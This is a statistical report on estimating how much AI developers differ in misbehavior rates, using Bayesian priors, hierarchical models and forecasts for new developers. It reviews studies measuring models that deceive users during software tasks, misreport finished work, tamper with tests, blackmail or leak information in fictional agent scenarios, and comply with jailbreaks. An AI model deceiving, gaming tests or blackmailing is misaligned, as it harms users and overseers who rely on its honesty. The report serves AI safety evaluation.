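Panaro and colleagues also tested how many past meta-analyses are needed to build such a prior. The table gives the 95th percentile of the learned prior for τ on the log odds ratio and log hazard ratio scales (hazard ratios compare how quickly events occur).

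| Meta-analyses used | Odds ratios | Hazard ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.82 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| All (346 and 144) | 0.82 | 0.61 |

A prior built from 20 meta-analyses came fairly close to the one built from the full set for odds ratios, but for hazard ratios its 95th percentile was less than a third as large. An analyst with only those 20 hazard-ratio meta-analyses could not have told from them that the prior was too narrow.

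Priors learned from large reference sets can also differ. Panaro and colleagues compare three learned priors for the log odds ratio. The 95th percentile for τ is 0.39 in IQWiG's prior, 0.78 in their own and 1.16 in Turner's. IQWiG's *New methodological approach allows more precise summary of study results* (2024) attributes the low values in IQWiG's prior to strict rules about which studies belong together. An evaluator faces a similar choice between the five companies that everyone counts as frontier developers and the twelve that have published safety policies. Using a learned prior replaces part of the judgment about the size of τ with a judgment about which reference set to use, which readers can at least inspect.

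### Letting several variances inform one another

An analyst who has no past analyses to draw on, but has several unknown variances in the current data, can give them one shared half-Cauchy prior and learn its scale from the data, as in Gelman's experiment with nine sources of variation. With four degrees of freedom, the data on any one source can't rule out a huge value, but the other eight sources show that huge values are rare. The half-Cauchy still allows an occasional large value, which suits experiments where only a few sources of variation matter.

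Gelman recommends a shared distribution whenever a model has several variances, and suggests that it could be the ultimate solution to the problem of having few groups. *Modelling heterogeneity variances in multiple treatment comparison meta-analysis* takes the simpler approach of giving each variance the same published prior, one of Turner's distributions. Because that prior is fixed, evidence about one variance doesn't directly change the prior for the others.

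*The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) applies a similar idea to genetics. It examines how consistently a genetic variant affects a transcription factor, a protein that switches genes on or off. Each pair of variant and protein has few studies and usually no earlier meta-analysis, so the paper builds its prior for τ from many other pairs.

### The same method for AI behaviors

For AI developers, the counterpart of a pair is a behavior, such as lying about finished work or tampering with tests. An evaluator could proceed in four steps:

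1. Test models from the same developers on many behaviors, and record the number of incidents and test runs for each model.
2. Give each behavior k its own mean μ_k, its own within-developer spread σ_k and its own between-developer spread τ_k.
3. Assume that the τ_k are draws from one distribution, such as a half-normal with unknown scale A, and fit all the behaviors together.
4. Use the resulting distribution for a new τ as the prior for the next behavior.

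The evaluator would then know roughly how much these developers tend to differ. If τ was below 1 for almost all of forty behaviors, a forecast for the forty-first shouldn't give much weight to τ = 4.

### Forty behaviors, six developers

The weakness of this plan, as with nine behaviors, is that every estimate of τ comes from the same six companies. The cost of this is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the evaluator knows all the developer effects exactly, τ is the same for all K behaviors, and a developer's effects on any two behaviors have correlation r. Two observed variances then have correlation r², and the relative standard error of their average over all the behaviors is

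√(2/(J − 1)) × √((1 + (K − 1)r²)/K)

The table applies this to forty behaviors and six developers.

| Correlation between behaviors | Equivalent number of independent behaviors | Relative standard error of τ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 8.9 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 57% |

The error is 63% with a single behavior and 33% with forty behaviors that have a correlation of 0.5. That is a large improvement, since matching it with a single behavior would take about twenty developers. But a standard analysis that assumes independence would give an error of 10% for the forty behaviors. Going from forty behaviors to eighty would only lower the true error to 32%.

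Medical collections have a milder version of this problem. Panaro and colleagues note that the same trials can appear in several of their meta-analyses, though they don't expect this to cause substantial bias. *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes of the risk difference, relative risk* checks its results by keeping only the largest meta-analysis from each review, which cuts the collection from 64,929 to 3,125. Applying the same rule to one group of six developers would leave only one behavior.

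There is also a risk of counting the same evidence twice. If the six developers happen to be unusually alike, the other behaviors will produce a prior that favors small τ, and the data on the new behavior will seem to confirm it. A better model splits each developer effect in two:

α_jk = λ_k g_j + δ_jk

Here g_j is developer j's general tendency to misbehave, λ_k is how strongly behavior k reflects it, and δ_jk is the part specific to that behavior. An evaluator can learn a lot about the typical size of δ from forty behaviors. But the evaluator still has only six values of g_j from which to estimate the spread of the general tendency, and a seventh developer could fall well outside the range of those six on every behavior at once.

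### Differences in scale and the choice of behaviors

Some tests also reveal differences between developers better than others. A developer effect of one logit raises a rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 98% only to 99.3%, which is fewer than two extra incidents in 100 runs per model. Tests on which nearly every model scores close to 0% or 100% therefore contain little information about τ. If the evaluator enters them as estimates of zero, they will pull the prior down, whereas a model of the raw counts gives them little weight.

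Some tests produce grades instead of rates, and a τ in grade points has no direct equivalent in logits. Medical statisticians partly solve this problem by using I², the share of the variation between study results that reflects real differences. *Empirical evidence about inconsistency among studies in a pair‐wise meta‐analysis* gives predictive distributions for I² that can inform priors for τ². But I² rises when studies get larger, even if τ stays the same. For AI tests, the intraclass correlation, τ²/(τ² + σ²), would be a better common measure because it doesn't depend on the number of test runs.

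Selective publication could bias the collected variance estimates upwards, because a test that clearly separates developers is more interesting to publish than one on which they all look the same. Suppose the true τ is 0.5 for every behavior, and evaluators publish only the half of their tests with the largest observed spread between six developers. Even with no measurement error, the average published variance would be 48% too high, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.61.

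The bias can also be downward. Turner and colleagues included sets of studies that reviewers had listed but not pooled, because the reviewers may have decided against pooling when the studies differed widely. They warn that their collection may still understate τ because it leaves out meta-analyses described only in the text of a review.

### What a reference collection would have to contain

A useful collection covering AI developers would need each model's incident counts, numbers of runs, developer, release date and test settings. Rankings or published values of τ wouldn't be enough. The people compiling the collection would have to choose the behaviors before seeing any results and report the results for all of them, including those on which developers barely differ. They should also sort behaviors into types, because a single prior for all behaviors would hide differences as large as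 the one between deaths and adverse events.

The hardest requirement to meet is having data on more than one group of developers. Smaller AI companies could form another group, as might firms in other industries where regulators record safety failures by company. These groups would be closer to independent samples than forty tests of the same six labs, but an evaluator would have to argue that the firms in them differ from one another about as much as frontier developers do. Where no relevant data exist, Rhodes and colleagues suggest building the prior from expert opinion.

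## What comparisons of AI models across developers have measured

Several studies from 2026 compare the behavior of models from different developers, and some estimate how much developers differ. Most cover four to twelve developers. Their authors disagree about whether such a small group can represent a larger population, so they use quite different methods.

### The share of variance between labs

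Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, gave models short scenarios with a blank to fill in from five options, scored from 1 to 5 on a tendency such as deferring to the user. Other blanks in the same scenario hide the purpose of the test. The first version of the paper covers four labs (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI). It fits a statistical model with random effects for lab and item, and reports intraclass correlations (ICCs) of 0.005 to 0.040 across six tendencies, without intervals.

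One of the six is authority-weighted sycophancy, the tendency to defer more to users who claim status or expertise. Its variance components are 0.027 between labs, 0.412 between items and 0.561 for everything else, so the ICC, the lab's share of the variation in single answers, is 0.027. Even if the four lab averages were known exactly, the chi-square method, with three degrees of freedom, would give a 95% interval for the between-lab variance of 0.32 to 13.9 times the estimate. With the other two components held fixed, the ICC could be anywhere from about 0.009 to 0.28.

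The first version also reports significant differences between labs on most of the tendencies it tested, with p-values as low as 3 in 100 million. These tests count every answer as a separate observation. They are good evidence that these labs' models answer these items differently, but if another thousand items were added, the p-values would be even smaller and the sample would still include only four labs.

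A more serious problem is that the analysis has no term for individual models. If models differed but labs did not, the lab averages would still differ by chance, depending on which models each lab released, and the analysis would count that as a lab effect. With three models per lab, the lab component would include a third of the variance between models.

An ICC of this kind can be low even when labs differ considerably, because most of the variance comes from single answers to single items. Averaging over 170 items reduces the residual variance from 0.561 to about 0.003, and the item component cancels out if every model answers the same items. The between-lab variance of 0.027 is then about eight times the remaining noise. For a forecast about whole models, the useful ICC is τ²/(τ² + σ²), which excludes item-level variance.

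### Developers compared with models

The revised version of Bosnjakovic's paper covers 18 tendencies in 18 models from six organizations. It drops the random effect for the lab and relies mainly on rankings. It also compares the spread of the organizations' averages with the spread of models within an organization. The ratio of the two ranges from 0.84 to 2.09.

A ratio near 1 is weaker evidence of developer differences than it looks. With three models per developer, the averages would have a spread of σ/√3, or about 0.58σ, even if developers did not differ. If we assume six developers with three models each, three times the squared ratio is roughly an F statistic with 5 and 12 degrees of freedom. The lowest ratio gives an F of 2.1, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 13% of the time. The highest gives an F of 13, which is very unlikely to arise by chance, even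 as the largest of several ratios.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied behavior closer to what a safety forecaster cares about. It tested 40 models from 12 organizations in fictional scenarios where an AI agent can blackmail someone or leak information, and recorded 100 decisions per model. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%, a gap of 6.3 logits. A second test measured how far models comply with harmful requests under jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training.

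Seven of the organizations had at least three models in the data, for a total of 33 models. Wang and colleagues ranked these models on safety, adjusted the ranks for scores on two knowledge tests, and calculated how much of the remaining variation lay between organizations. The share was 51% for blackmail and leaking and 67% for jailbreaks.

These percentages still include chance variation in which models were released. The same F calculation can remove this variation and add an interval. The table gives the resulting estimates of τ²/(τ² + σ²).

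| Data | Developers | Between-developer share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnjakovic, tendency with the lowest ratio | 6 | 27% | 0% to 81% |
| Bosnjakovic, tendency with the highest ratio | 6 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| Wang and colleagues, blackmail and leaking | 7 | 43% | 10% to 82% |
| Wang and colleagues, jailbreaks | 7 | 63% | 31% to 91% |

The intervals are approximate because Wang and colleagues' data are ranks and their groups range from three to eight models. They use their percentages only to describe these organizations and decline to generalize to others, so extending the results to a population of developers goes beyond their analysis.

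For blackmail and leaking, the interval for τ runs from 0.33 to 2.2 times σ. If σ is one logit, 95% of developers would have odds of misbehavior within a factor of two of the median at the low end of the interval, and within a factor of about 70 at the high end. The interval excludes zero, which suggests that developers differ on this behavior, but the size of the difference is almost as uncertain as in the six-developer example.

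With only a handful of developers, more test questions would hardly improve estimates of the variance between them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in leaderboards for AI agents, where the scarce units are scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Most of the benchmarks analyzed had only two or three scaffolds, so even an unlimited number of extra tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097 on a 0-to-1 scale.

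### Agreement between rankings

Bosnjakovic's main result in the revised version is that organizations rank in roughly the same order on different tendencies. The evidence is Kendall's W, which is 1 if every tendency ranks the organizations in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. W is 0.527 for five organizations ranked on 14 tendencies where one end of the scale is clearly a fault. Anthropic comes first or second on 13 of the 14, and Meta comes last on ten. Where the scale measures an ideological lean instead of a fault, W is 0.289, a value that random orders could easily produce (p = 0.48).

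W contains no information about the size of τ, because dividing every developer effect by ten would leave the ranks unchanged. W does help to estimate how strongly one behavior predicts another. A value of 0.527 implies an average rank correlation of 0.49 between pairs of tendencies. The formula given earlier for correlated behaviors implies that, at this correlation, the 14 tendencies would determine τ about as well as two or three independent ones.

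The p-value for the agreement is 6 in a million, but the null hypothesis is only that each tendency ranks the organizations at random and independently of the others. An organization's average is based on the same models for every tendency, so one generally poor model lowers its organization's rank on many tendencies and produces agreement without any developer effect. If developers were identical but individual models' scores on any two tendencies correlated at about 0.6, W would average about 0.53, almost exactly the observed value.

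Bosnjakovic acknowledges that the organizations' line-ups are not comparable, since Anthropic's includes a flagship model while Google's consists mostly of its smaller Flash models. Bosnjakovic treats this as a limit on generalizing that doesn't undermine the agreement between rankings. That seems too generous, because we would expect the same agreement if some line-ups contained weaker models. A better test would shuffle the models between organizations, keeping each model's 14 scores together, and count how often W was at least 0.527.

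Bosnjakovic retested one tendency, false balance (treating both sides of a lopsided question as equal), with a reversed scale and new items. OpenAI's models again did best and Meta's worst. The instrument gives repeatable results for these organizations, so the estimate of τ is limited by the number of organizations and the choice of models rather than by measurement error.

### How one model can change a developer's average

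Bosnjakovic attributes much of Meta's low rank to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with eight billion parameters. Without it, Meta moved from fifth place to third or fourth on three tendencies but stayed last on three others. Anthropic's models, in contrast, are within 0.05 to 0.22 points of one another.

The effect on τ can also be large. In the running example of six developers with four models each, REML estimates τ as 0.68. Suppose the worst developer's four models score 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 3.0. Removing the last one, out of 24 models in total, lowers the developer's average from 1.2 to 0.6 and reduces the estimate of τ by almost a third, to about 0.47.

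Whether to exclude such a model depends on what the evaluator wants to forecast. An evaluator predicting how a new developer's flagship will behave has good reason to exclude small models, because the flagship is not drawn from a population that includes them. The evaluator could instead keep them and adjust for size, which uses all the data but assumes that size has the same effect at every developer. Either way, it is best to set the rule before looking at the results, because with three or four models per developer, someone who chooses afterwards can change τ substantially while giving a plausible reason for each exclusion.

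A developer's average can also hide how a specific configuration of a model behaves. Bosnjakovic concludes that people who deploy a model should test the configuration they use and treat the organization's record only as a prior. The paper's statistical inference does not extend to unseen models.

### Trends that differ between developers

Bosnjakovic also compared successive generations of models at four companies, such as GPT-4.1 with GPT-5. The newer model had the lower (better) score in 26 of 30 comparisons. The paper reports a p-value of 3 in 100,000, which assumes that all 30 comparisons are independent, but they come from only four pairs of models. If each pair counts once, all four improved, and by chance alone all four would change in the same direction one time in eight.

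The rankings of organizations stayed largely the same despite this improvement. On authority-weighted sycophancy, Anthropic's oldest model scored lower than most other organizations' newest models. This somewhat supports the assumption that a developer effect persists across model generations, though the evidence covers only one tendency and one developer.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tests 75 model configurations of different sizes on dilemmas in which a self-driving car has to hit one of two groups. The outcome is the distance between a model's preferences and those of people who took the same test. To estimate how trends vary between groups of models, Takemoto fitted a separate intercept and slope for each of five families: DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and "Other".

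The average slope is −0.12 on logarithmic scales, so a model ten times as large is about 24% closer to human preferences. The estimated standard deviation of the slopes is 0.017. Taken at face value, this means 95% of families have slopes between about −0.15 and −0.09, so their models get 18% to 30% closer to human preferences with each tenfold increase in size.

With five groups, the upper limit for a standard deviation is 2.87 times the estimate, even if the analyst knows every slope exactly. At that limit, the spread would be 0.049 and the range would widen to about −0.22 to −0.02. A tenfold increase in size might then reduce the distance by 39% in one family and by 5% in another. The conclusion that larger models are closer to human preferences still holds, but the 24% reduction is a poor guide to the reduction in a new family.

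Even the sign is less certain than this suggests. "Other" mixes GPT, Claude and Mistral models from three companies, so it is not a single family. An average over several companies tends to be closer to the overall mean than one company's results, which makes families look more alike. With only the four genuine families, the multiplier rises from 2.87 to 3.73, and the same estimate of 0.017 then gives a range from −0.24 to just above zero.

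The data also seem unable to support this model. The estimated correlation between intercepts and slopes is exactly −1, the kind of result that Chung and colleagues found in most of their simulated data sets with five groups. Taken literally, this correlation means that the lines for all five families cross at a single point. With size in billions of parameters, that point is at about 13 billion, where the model implies that families do not differ.

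The estimated spread of slopes also depends heavily on the other predictors. It is 0.014 with size alone, 0.009 after adding the release date, 0.005 after adding whether the model uses extended reasoning, and 0.017 after letting the effect of reasoning vary with size. The average slope changes much less, from −0.096 to −0.120. As in the simulation studies, the data give a reasonably good estimate of the average but a poor estimate of the variation between groups. Using the same 75 configurations, an evaluator who took 0.005 as the true spread would get a range for new families less than a third as wide as one who took 0.017.

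### Deleting and resampling developers

Wang and colleagues check how much their results depend on particular organizations, using two methods that keep all of an organization's models together. They don't fit a distribution of developer effects.

The first method, leave-one-organization-out, repeats the analysis, leaving out all of one organization's models each time. Wang and colleagues applied it to the relation between two safety benchmarks. In R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe, and Wang and colleagues scored how often they correctly recognized harmless records. AgentHarm measures whether a model carries out harmful tasks. In the first seven models, the rank correlation between the two scores was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models from eight organizations, it was 0.02. Leaving out one organization at a time gave values from −0.22 to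 0.39.

So depending on which organization's models were missing, a researcher could have reported either that the two kinds of safety trade off weakly or that they go together. The seven-model result was not unusual either. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

The range from such deletions is usually much narrower than a confidence interval. If the six developer effects in the running example are known exactly, their standard deviation is 0.84. Deleting one developer at a time gives values from 0.67 to 0.94, while the chi-square interval for τ runs from 0.5 to 2.1. Each deletion keeps five of the same six developers, so the results vary much less than they would with six new developers.

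The same caution applies to Wang and colleagues' percentages for blackmail and leaking. They also report a related measure of the differences between organizations, 0.34, which stays between 0.27 and 0.39 whichever organization they leave out. Despite this apparent stability, the approximate interval for the between-developer share of variance in the same data ran from 10% to 82%.

Another of their results shows how stability under deletion can mislead. Among their original models, scores on the knowledge tests had a correlation of 0.60 with success on ordinary tasks but −0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaking. The difference between the correlations, −1.00 after rounding, stayed between −1.16 and −0.90 whichever organization they deleted. They then tested 19 further models on blackmail and leaking, and the correlation between knowledge scores and avoiding these behaviors was 0.07. The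 change could be due to chance, because the interval for the shift in the combined data includes zero. But deleting organizations from the original group could not have shown that new models might look so different.

The second method is the organization bootstrap. The analyst draws eight times at random from the eight organizations in the data, putting each one back before the next draw. Some organizations appear more than once and others not at all, and all of an organization's models are included each time it is drawn. The analyst recalculates the result for each resample and takes the middle 95% of the values as the interval. Eight organizations allow only 6,435 different combinations, so a computer can go through all of them instead of drawing at random.

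Wang and colleagues resampled organizations to get an interval for their largest correlation, 0.72, between safety on AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks after adjusting for the knowledge tests. The interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Two models had no valid AgentHarm score, and if both had scored 0.90 for safety, the interval would have run from −0.22 to 0.90. A test that treated the 19 models as separate units gave a p-value of 0.0005, which makes the evidence look much stronger than resampling organizations does.

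The bootstrap works less well for τ, because a resample can't contain a developer more extreme than those in the data. For the six known effects, the largest possible standard deviation is 1.31, which comes from drawing the best developer three times and the worst three times. The bootstrap interval must therefore end below 1.31, although values up to 2.1 are compatible with the data. Resamples also vary too little on average, because six draws include only about four different developers. Their average variance is five-sixths of the observed variance.

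Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, tested prediction by deleting one lab at a time and fitting a line to the other labs' coding and science scores. For the four labs with at least three models, the line missed the deleted lab's science scores by 6.5 to 12.4 percentage points on average. This test is closer to forecasting for a new developer, and an evaluator could do the same with rates of misbehavior. But each deletion gives only one test case, so six developers give six. That might be enough to expose a badly wrong forecast, but it is too few to check whether a 95% interval has 95% coverage.

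### Developer differences in capability

Far more data exist on capabilities. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They predicted the logit of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from the model's training compute, release period and developer. They treated developers as fixed effects, with a separate constant for each of ten companies relative to a baseline group of small developers.

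A developer's constant, ν, can be converted into compute efficiency. If the score rises by β for each tenfold increase in compute, the developer needs 10^(ν/β) times less compute than the baseline to reach the same score. This factor is 2.3 for DeepSeek and about 60 for Microsoft and Nvidia. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

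Some of the developer estimates are very imprecise. OpenAI's constant is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, which is compatible with anything from a fifth of the baseline's efficiency to about 550 times the baseline's. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are similar. These companies' models use far more compute than most others in the data, so a small error in β has a large effect on their constants.

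The standard errors for Microsoft and Nvidia are below 0.09, which is probably too small. Mertens and colleagues cluster the standard errors by developer, but they also fit a separate constant for each company, which makes that company's residuals add up to zero. The calculation therefore misses most of the uncertainty from having few models per company.

Mertens and colleagues don't estimate τ, but their ten constants allow a rough calculation. The constants have a standard deviation of 0.36 logits, or 0.46 on a scale where 1 is a tenfold difference in compute. That would put 95% of developers within a factor of 8 of the median developer's efficiency. Even if all ten constants were exact, the chi-square interval for that factor would run from 4 to 45. For models from a single developer, the corresponding factor is about 17 if their efficiencies follow a bell curve. Developers therefore probably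 differ less than models from the same developer do, but the interval includes 17, so they could differ more.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) divided the variation in scores on a public leaderboard of over 4,000 models into parts due to the benchmark, the model's architecture, its contributor and other factors. About 9% was due to the contributor. The contributors are 714 accounts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, or up to 1,163 groups if the analyst splits accounts further, for example by whether a model is still available. With 714 groups, the relative standard error of a variance could in theory be as low as 5%, compared with 63% for six groups.

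Most of these contributors modify existing models, unlike frontier labs, so the 9% is not a good estimate of τ for frontier developers. The study is more useful as a warning that even hundreds of groups may be too few to estimate many variances and correlations at once. When the analysis allowed intercepts and slopes to be correlated, the contributor share rose to 12% and the fit became singular.

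These results provide little evidence about misbehavior. A company that uses compute efficiently may not build models that behave well, and Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which do extended step-by-step work before answering. Capability data might still help in choosing the form of the statistical model. For example, models from one developer can differ greatly in capability, which is a reason to be wary of any comparison that uses a single model per company.

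### Deception tests with few models

*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) measures how often seven models from several providers deceive the user during software work. The overall rates are 50% for active deception and 64% for passive deception. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 has rates of 3.3% and 0%, respectively, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has rates of 2.5% and 44%.

The two models are almost identical on active deception but more than three logits apart on passive deception. A prior for τ that suits one behavior may therefore be far too narrow for another, even when the behaviors have similar names.

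The results also fit a normal distribution of developer effects poorly. Two of the seven models have active deception rates near 3%. The percentages imply 120 tasks per model for each type of deception, so the other five must average 69%. The standard deviation across all seven is about two logits or more, which is larger than if rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

That figure can't be used as an estimate of τ, however, because with only one model from a developer, we can't tell whether a low rate reflects the developer or that particular model. From seven models by seven developers, we can estimate only the sum τ² + σ². If the standard deviation of 2 logits were entirely due to developers, τ would be 2. If developers and models contributed equally to the variance, τ would be about 1.4. The split hardly matters for predicting a single model from a new developer, because that forecast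 depends on the sum, but it matters a great deal for predicting the next model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

None of these studies reports an interval for τ. The intervals given above for the between-developer share come from summary figures and rest on assumptions about group sizes and normality that the original authors did not make. Anyone with the incident counts for each model could get better intervals by fitting the hierarchical model directly. *SWE-DeceptionBench* would need at least a second model from most of its providers for this analysis to separate τ from σ. Wang and colleagues' blackmail and leaking data are the best starting point of the data sets described here because they include at least three models from each of seven organizations and 100 decisions from every model.

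## How the choice of prior changes the risk predicted for a new or future developer

None of the AI comparisons measures τ precisely, so a forecast for a new developer has to average over many possible values of τ, weighted partly by the prior.

### From an uncertain τ to a forecast

Start with the best case again, in which the evaluator knows all J developer effects exactly. Let m be the mean of the developers' logits and s their standard deviation. A new developer's logit, θ, is uncertain for two reasons even if τ is known. The developer will differ from the population mean μ, with variance τ², and m is only an estimate of μ, with variance τ²/J. With a flat prior on μ, the forecast is therefore

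θ ~ Normal(m, τ²(1 + 1/J))

If τ is unknown, the forecast is the average of these normal distributions over the posterior for τ:

p(θ | data) = ∫ Normal(θ; m, τ²(1 + 1/J)) × p(τ | data) dτ

This is the predictive distribution. It mixes narrow normal curves with wide ones, so it has heavier tails than any single normal curve with the same centre. Two of the flat priors discussed earlier give an exact answer, a Student-t distribution:

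- flat on log τ: (θ − m) / (s√(1 + 1/J)) follows a t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom
- flat on τ: the same ratio, divided by √((J − 1)/(J − 2)), follows a t distribution with J − 2 degrees of freedom

The first of these is also the standard non-Bayesian answer. If developer effects are normal, a 95% interval based on it contains the new developer's logit in exactly 95% of repeated samples. Other priors need numerical integration. The software described by Röver integrates over μ with exact formulas and over τ numerically, which is fast because τ is only one dimension.

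### A seventh developer

Suppose six developers have a mean logit of −4 (a rate of about 1.8%) and an observed spread of 0.8 logits, with negligible sampling noise and a flat prior on μ. The table gives the chance that a seventh developer's typical rate of misbehavior exceeds 10% or 50%, and its expected rate (the average over the whole predictive distribution). The example is invented, and the figures were calculated for this report by numerical integration over τ.

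| Treatment of τ | Chance of exceeding 10% | Chance of exceeding 50% | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, τ = 0.8 | 1.8% | 0.0002% | 2.5% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.012% | 2.5% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 4.1% | 0.12% | 3.0% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 4.5% | 0.22% | 3.1% |
| Flat on log τ | 4.6% | 0.28% | 3.1% |
| Uniform on τ | 6.8% | 0.72% | 3.8% |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the chance of exceeding 10% rises about fourfold, from one in 54 to one in 15. The chance of exceeding 50% rises almost 4,000-fold, from about one in 540,000 to one in 140. Even without the plug-in estimate, which few statisticians would defend here, the chance of exceeding 50% differs by a factor of 60 between the most and least cautious priors.

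The reason is the shape of the normal curve. A rate of 10% is 1.8 logits above the mean, and a rate of 50% is 4 logits above it. These distances are 2.1 and 4.6 standard deviations of the forecast if τ is 0.8, but only 1.0 and 2.3 if τ is 1.6. Doubling τ therefore raises the chance of a rate above 10% from 1.8% to 15%, a factor of eight, and the chance of a rate above 50% from 0.0002% to 1.0%, a factor of more than 5,000.

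The data from six developers make large values of τ improbable but don't exclude them. Under the uniform prior, the posterior probability that τ exceeds 2 is only 6%, but these values account for about a quarter of the chance that a new developer's risk exceeds 10% and nearly three-quarters of the chance that it exceeds 50%. The chance of exceeding 50% therefore depends mainly on how quickly the prior falls between τ = 0.8 and τ = 2. The prior density at τ = 2 is 0.1% of the density at τ = 0.8 for the half-normal with scale 0.5, 19% for the half-normal with scale 1, and 33% for the half-Cauchy.

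The assumption that developer effects are normal matters at least as much for the extreme threshold. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, note that by Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/t² of the values in a distribution of any shape lie more than t standard deviations from the mean. If the evaluator knew that μ was −4 and τ was 0.8, a rate of 50% would be five standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution gives a rate at least that high a probability of 0.00003%, while Chebyshev's inequality allows up to 4%. Hardly anyone would expect that worst case, but data from six developers can't establish which shape is right.

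The table describes a developer's typical rate. A single model from the seventh developer also differs from that developer's average, which makes a forecast for that model less sensitive to τ. If σ = 1, the chance that the model's rate exceeds 10% is 8.6% with the plug-in estimate and 12% under the uniform prior. The chance that it exceeds 50% is 0.12% with the plug-in estimate and 1.2% under the uniform prior. Before comparing priors, an evaluator should decide whether to forecast the developer's typical rate or the rate of a single model.

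### Developers already in the data

In the same example, τ has no effect on the estimates for the six observed developers, because the evaluator knows their typical rates exactly.

In the earlier example with σ = 1 and four models per developer, τ hardly changed the forecast for a known developer. If that developer's average is exactly −4, the chance that its next model exceeds 10% is 4.5% if τ = 0.5 and 5.2% if τ = 2. For a model from a seventh developer, the same two values of τ give 5.3% and 21%. The difference is greater still at 50%, where the chance doubles for the observed developer and rises about 200-fold for the new one. (These figures treat μ as known.)

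Because of partial pooling, τ matters more for a developer far from the mean. If a developer's four models average two logits above the mean, the chance that its next model exceeds 10% is 22% with τ = 0.5 and 53% with τ = 2.

Estimating τ can also make intervals for observed groups too narrow. *Study specific prediction intervals for random‐effects meta‐analysis* reports simulations with normally distributed outcomes. The 95% intervals for studies already in the data had the right coverage when τ² was known, but their coverage was too low whenever τ² was estimated and the studies really differed.

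### Several generations ahead

Forecasts for future models also depend on τ_γ, the spread of developers' trends in logits per generation. If trends are unrelated to current levels, the spread between developers after h generations is

√(τ² + h²τ_γ²)

The spread contributed by trends grows in proportion to the horizon. After three generations, a τ_γ of 0.2 contributes 0.6 logits and a τ_γ of 0.6 contributes 1.8. Combined with a current spread of 0.8, these give total spreads of 1.0 and 2.0 logits. The table shows the resulting risk if the mean stays at −4 and the evaluator knows all these quantities exactly.

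| | Chance of exceeding 10% | Chance of exceeding 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.2% | 0.00003% |
| Three generations on, τ_γ = 0.2 | 3.6% | 0.003% |
| Three generations on, τ_γ = 0.6 | 18% | 2.1% |

The data could easily fail to distinguish the two cases. Suppose six developers have four generations each, σ = 1, and the fitted slopes have a standard deviation of 0.6. Noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.45. The likelihoods of τ_γ = 0.2 and τ_γ = 0.6 are then within 3% of each other, so whether the predicted risk is closer to 3.6% or 18% depends on the prior on τ_γ.

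Observed developers lose much of their advantage over new ones here. Even with data from four of a developer's own generations, its trend remains uncertain by 0.18 logits per generation if τ_γ is 0.2 and by 0.36 if τ_γ is 0.6. Over three generations, this adds 0.5 or 1.1 logits of uncertainty to the developer's forecast.

The formula assumes that each developer's trend is linear. With τ_γ = 0.6, the spread after six generations would be 3.7 logits, and 95% of developers would have odds within a factor of about 1,400 of the median. Companies copy each other's methods and respond to bad publicity, so trends that far apart probably wouldn't last. A forecaster looking that far ahead needs a model in which trends fade, but the rate of fading would be another parameter that can hardly be estimated from six developers.

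### Several new developers at once

A regulator may care more about whether any of several new companies turns out badly. Under the uniform prior, each new company has a 6.8% chance of exceeding 10%, and the chance that at least one of five does is 24%. If the five were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.932⁵, or 30%.

The companies are independent only for someone who already knows μ and τ. For everyone else, the same unknown τ applies to all five. If it is small, probably none of them will exceed the limit, and if it is large, several may. Let q(μ, τ) be the chance that one new developer exceeds the limit, given μ and τ. The chance that at least one of n does so is

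1 − E[(1 − q(μ, τ))ⁿ]

where E is the average over the posterior. Multiplying independent chances uses the average of q instead, which always gives a figure at least as high.

By contrast, sharing raises the chance of several bad outcomes. The chance that two new developers both exceed 10% is 1.3%, almost three times the 0.46% it would be if their risks were independent. If the first exceeds 10%, the chance that the second will too rises from 6.8% to 19%, because the first result is evidence that developers differ more than the original six suggested, or that their mean is higher.

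In each run of a simulation, the analyst should draw μ and τ once and generate all the new developers from those values. Drawing a new τ for each developer would bring back the independence error.

### How well prediction intervals have performed with few studies

Meta-analysts have studied the same forecasting problem with trials in place of developers. Their standard interval, already applied above to the heart-failure trials, comes from Higgins and colleagues:

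μ̂ ± t × √(τ̂² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the mean and t comes from a t distribution with J − 2 degrees of freedom. Higgins and colleagues describe J − 2 as a compromise, since the right number depends on how much the studies differ and how noisy they are. In the six-developer example, the upper end of this interval is a rate of 17%, compared with 14% under a flat prior on log τ and 21% under a flat prior on τ.

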